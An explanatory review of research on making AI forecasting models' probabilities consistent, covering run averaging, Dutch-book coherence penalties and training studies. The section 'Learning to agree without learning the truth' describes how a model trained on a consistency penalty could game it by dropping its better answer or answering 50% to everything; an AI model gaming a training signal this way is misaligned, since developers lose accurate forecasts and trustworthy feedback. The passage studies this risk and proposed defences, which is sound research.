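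Making the forecasts perfectly consistent was easy but did little by itself to improve accuracy. Moving them to the nearest coherent forecasts improved accuracy less than averaging ten runs did, although averaging left more than half of the inconsistency. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 its own forecasts without the explanations and told it to make them coherent, it did, but the forecasts became less accurate. The full method had a better Brier score than the average of ten runs, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

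The ten runs also show how much of the inconsistency was noise. Averaging them reduced the squared residual by 76% for negations and by 21% for longer lists of outcomes. Averaging ten independent runs removes 90% of the noise, so noise accounted for about 84% of the squared residual for negations but only about 24% for the lists. A pull toward 50% could produce this pattern, since it would make forecasts inconsistent for lists but not for negations. However, when Yuan and colleagues pushed every forecast away from 50% by a fixed rule, the inconsistency grew by 28% and the Brier score got 1.7% worse, so this correction didn't fix the pull, if there was one.

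### Training a model to be consistent

A developer could also train the forecaster itself to be consistent, even with questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a penalty based on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. The penalty is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee when the total size of the bets is limited to one ticket that pays a dollar.

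If a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the bettor sells the model half a ticket on each. The bettor takes in 25 + 30 = 55 cents and pays out 50 cents whatever happens, so the penalty is 0.05. The penalty for any negation pair is half the absolute residual, so it gives no extra weight to answers near 0 and 1, unlike the profit that Paleka and colleagues calculate.

Because the theorem works in both directions, a penalty of zero means no further test of the same probabilities could find an incoherence. A fixed list of checks doesn't guarantee this. But the calculation has to cover every possible combination of outcomes, and 20 unrelated yes/no events have more than a million. Andrews describes similar penalties for choices about what to buy on a budget and how to invest under uncertainty, but doesn't test any of them in training.

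Several studies that Andrews cites made models more consistent through training. Betz and Richardson (2023) had models trained on synthetic data learn from their own output, and Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models with a penalty for inconsistent predictions. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, and the model also became more consistent, although consistency was not a target.

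The last two studies gave models correct answers or real outcomes to learn from, so they are evidence that learning to be accurate can make a model more consistent. There is less evidence that making a model more consistent can make it more accurate. Andrews reports gains in consistency but none in accuracy from the studies by Betz and Richardson and by Kim and colleagues. In the closest case, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) trained a forecasting model on invented purchases by perfectly consistent shoppers, and it became much better at predicting what consumers choose. But that model learned how consistent shoppers behave, which is different from learning to agree with itself.

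### Learning to agree without learning the truth

The main objection to this kind of training is that a model can learn to agree with itself without learning anything true. A penalty on the residual of a negation pair pushes both answers equally hard, even if only one is wrong. A model could reduce the penalty by abandoning its better answer or by answering 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could game consistency in this way if trained for it. Andrews recommends using such penalties only alongside other training signals.

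One reply is to use many different checks, and Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing them at random for each question. This would catch a model that always answers 50%. It would also make it less useful for a model to improve on one identity while getting worse on others, as ArbitrageForecaster did with negations. But the forecaster described earlier, which treats every basic event as an independent coin toss, would pass any number of checks and would score zero even on Andrews's complete penalty.

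Andrews and Paleka et al. both suggest another defence, having a second model search for questions that the first will answer inconsistently. Andrews also suggests asking the model each problem in several wordings. A model could then no longer succeed by learning to handle a few familiar kinds of test.

However, this search would also find faulty questions, and training on them would punish the model for correct answers. Yuan and colleagues read 150 groups of generated questions and found no faults, so they can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of groups are faulty. That rate may be harmless when a tester picks questions at random, but a model rewarded for finding large residuals would pick the faulty ones far more often.

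Neither defence gives the model information about the world, so it still needs some known outcomes to learn from. When those make its answer to one question more accurate, consistency can make its answer to a related question more accurate too. Yuan and colleagues didn't use the outcomes of the negated questions in training, yet the Brier score on them fell by 20%, from 0.176 to 0.141. Subtracting GPT-5.1's original forecasts from 1 would alone have improved the score by 14%, because those forecasts were better than its forecasts for the negated questions.
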